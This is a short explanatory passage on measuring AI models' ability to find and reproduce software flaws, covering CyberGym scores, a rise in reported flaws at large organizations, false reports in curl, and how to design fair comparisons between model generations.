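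Some benchmarks understate the gap between model generations. On CyberGym, where the agent only has to reproduce a described flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the realistic maximum. Early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had the same problem, and some used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview.

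It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to use the model, so the increase may partly come from searching more code. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

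Selection matters more here than on ExploitGym because the agent has to decide where to look. An older model might recognize a flaw when shown the right file, yet never open that file by itself. More runs, each starting with a different file, would help such a model even if its skill stayed the same. A fair comparison would give the older and newer models the same files, one per run, with the same budget for each. This would show how much better the newer model is at recognizing flaws, and a second set of runs without assigned files would show how much better it is at choosing where to look.
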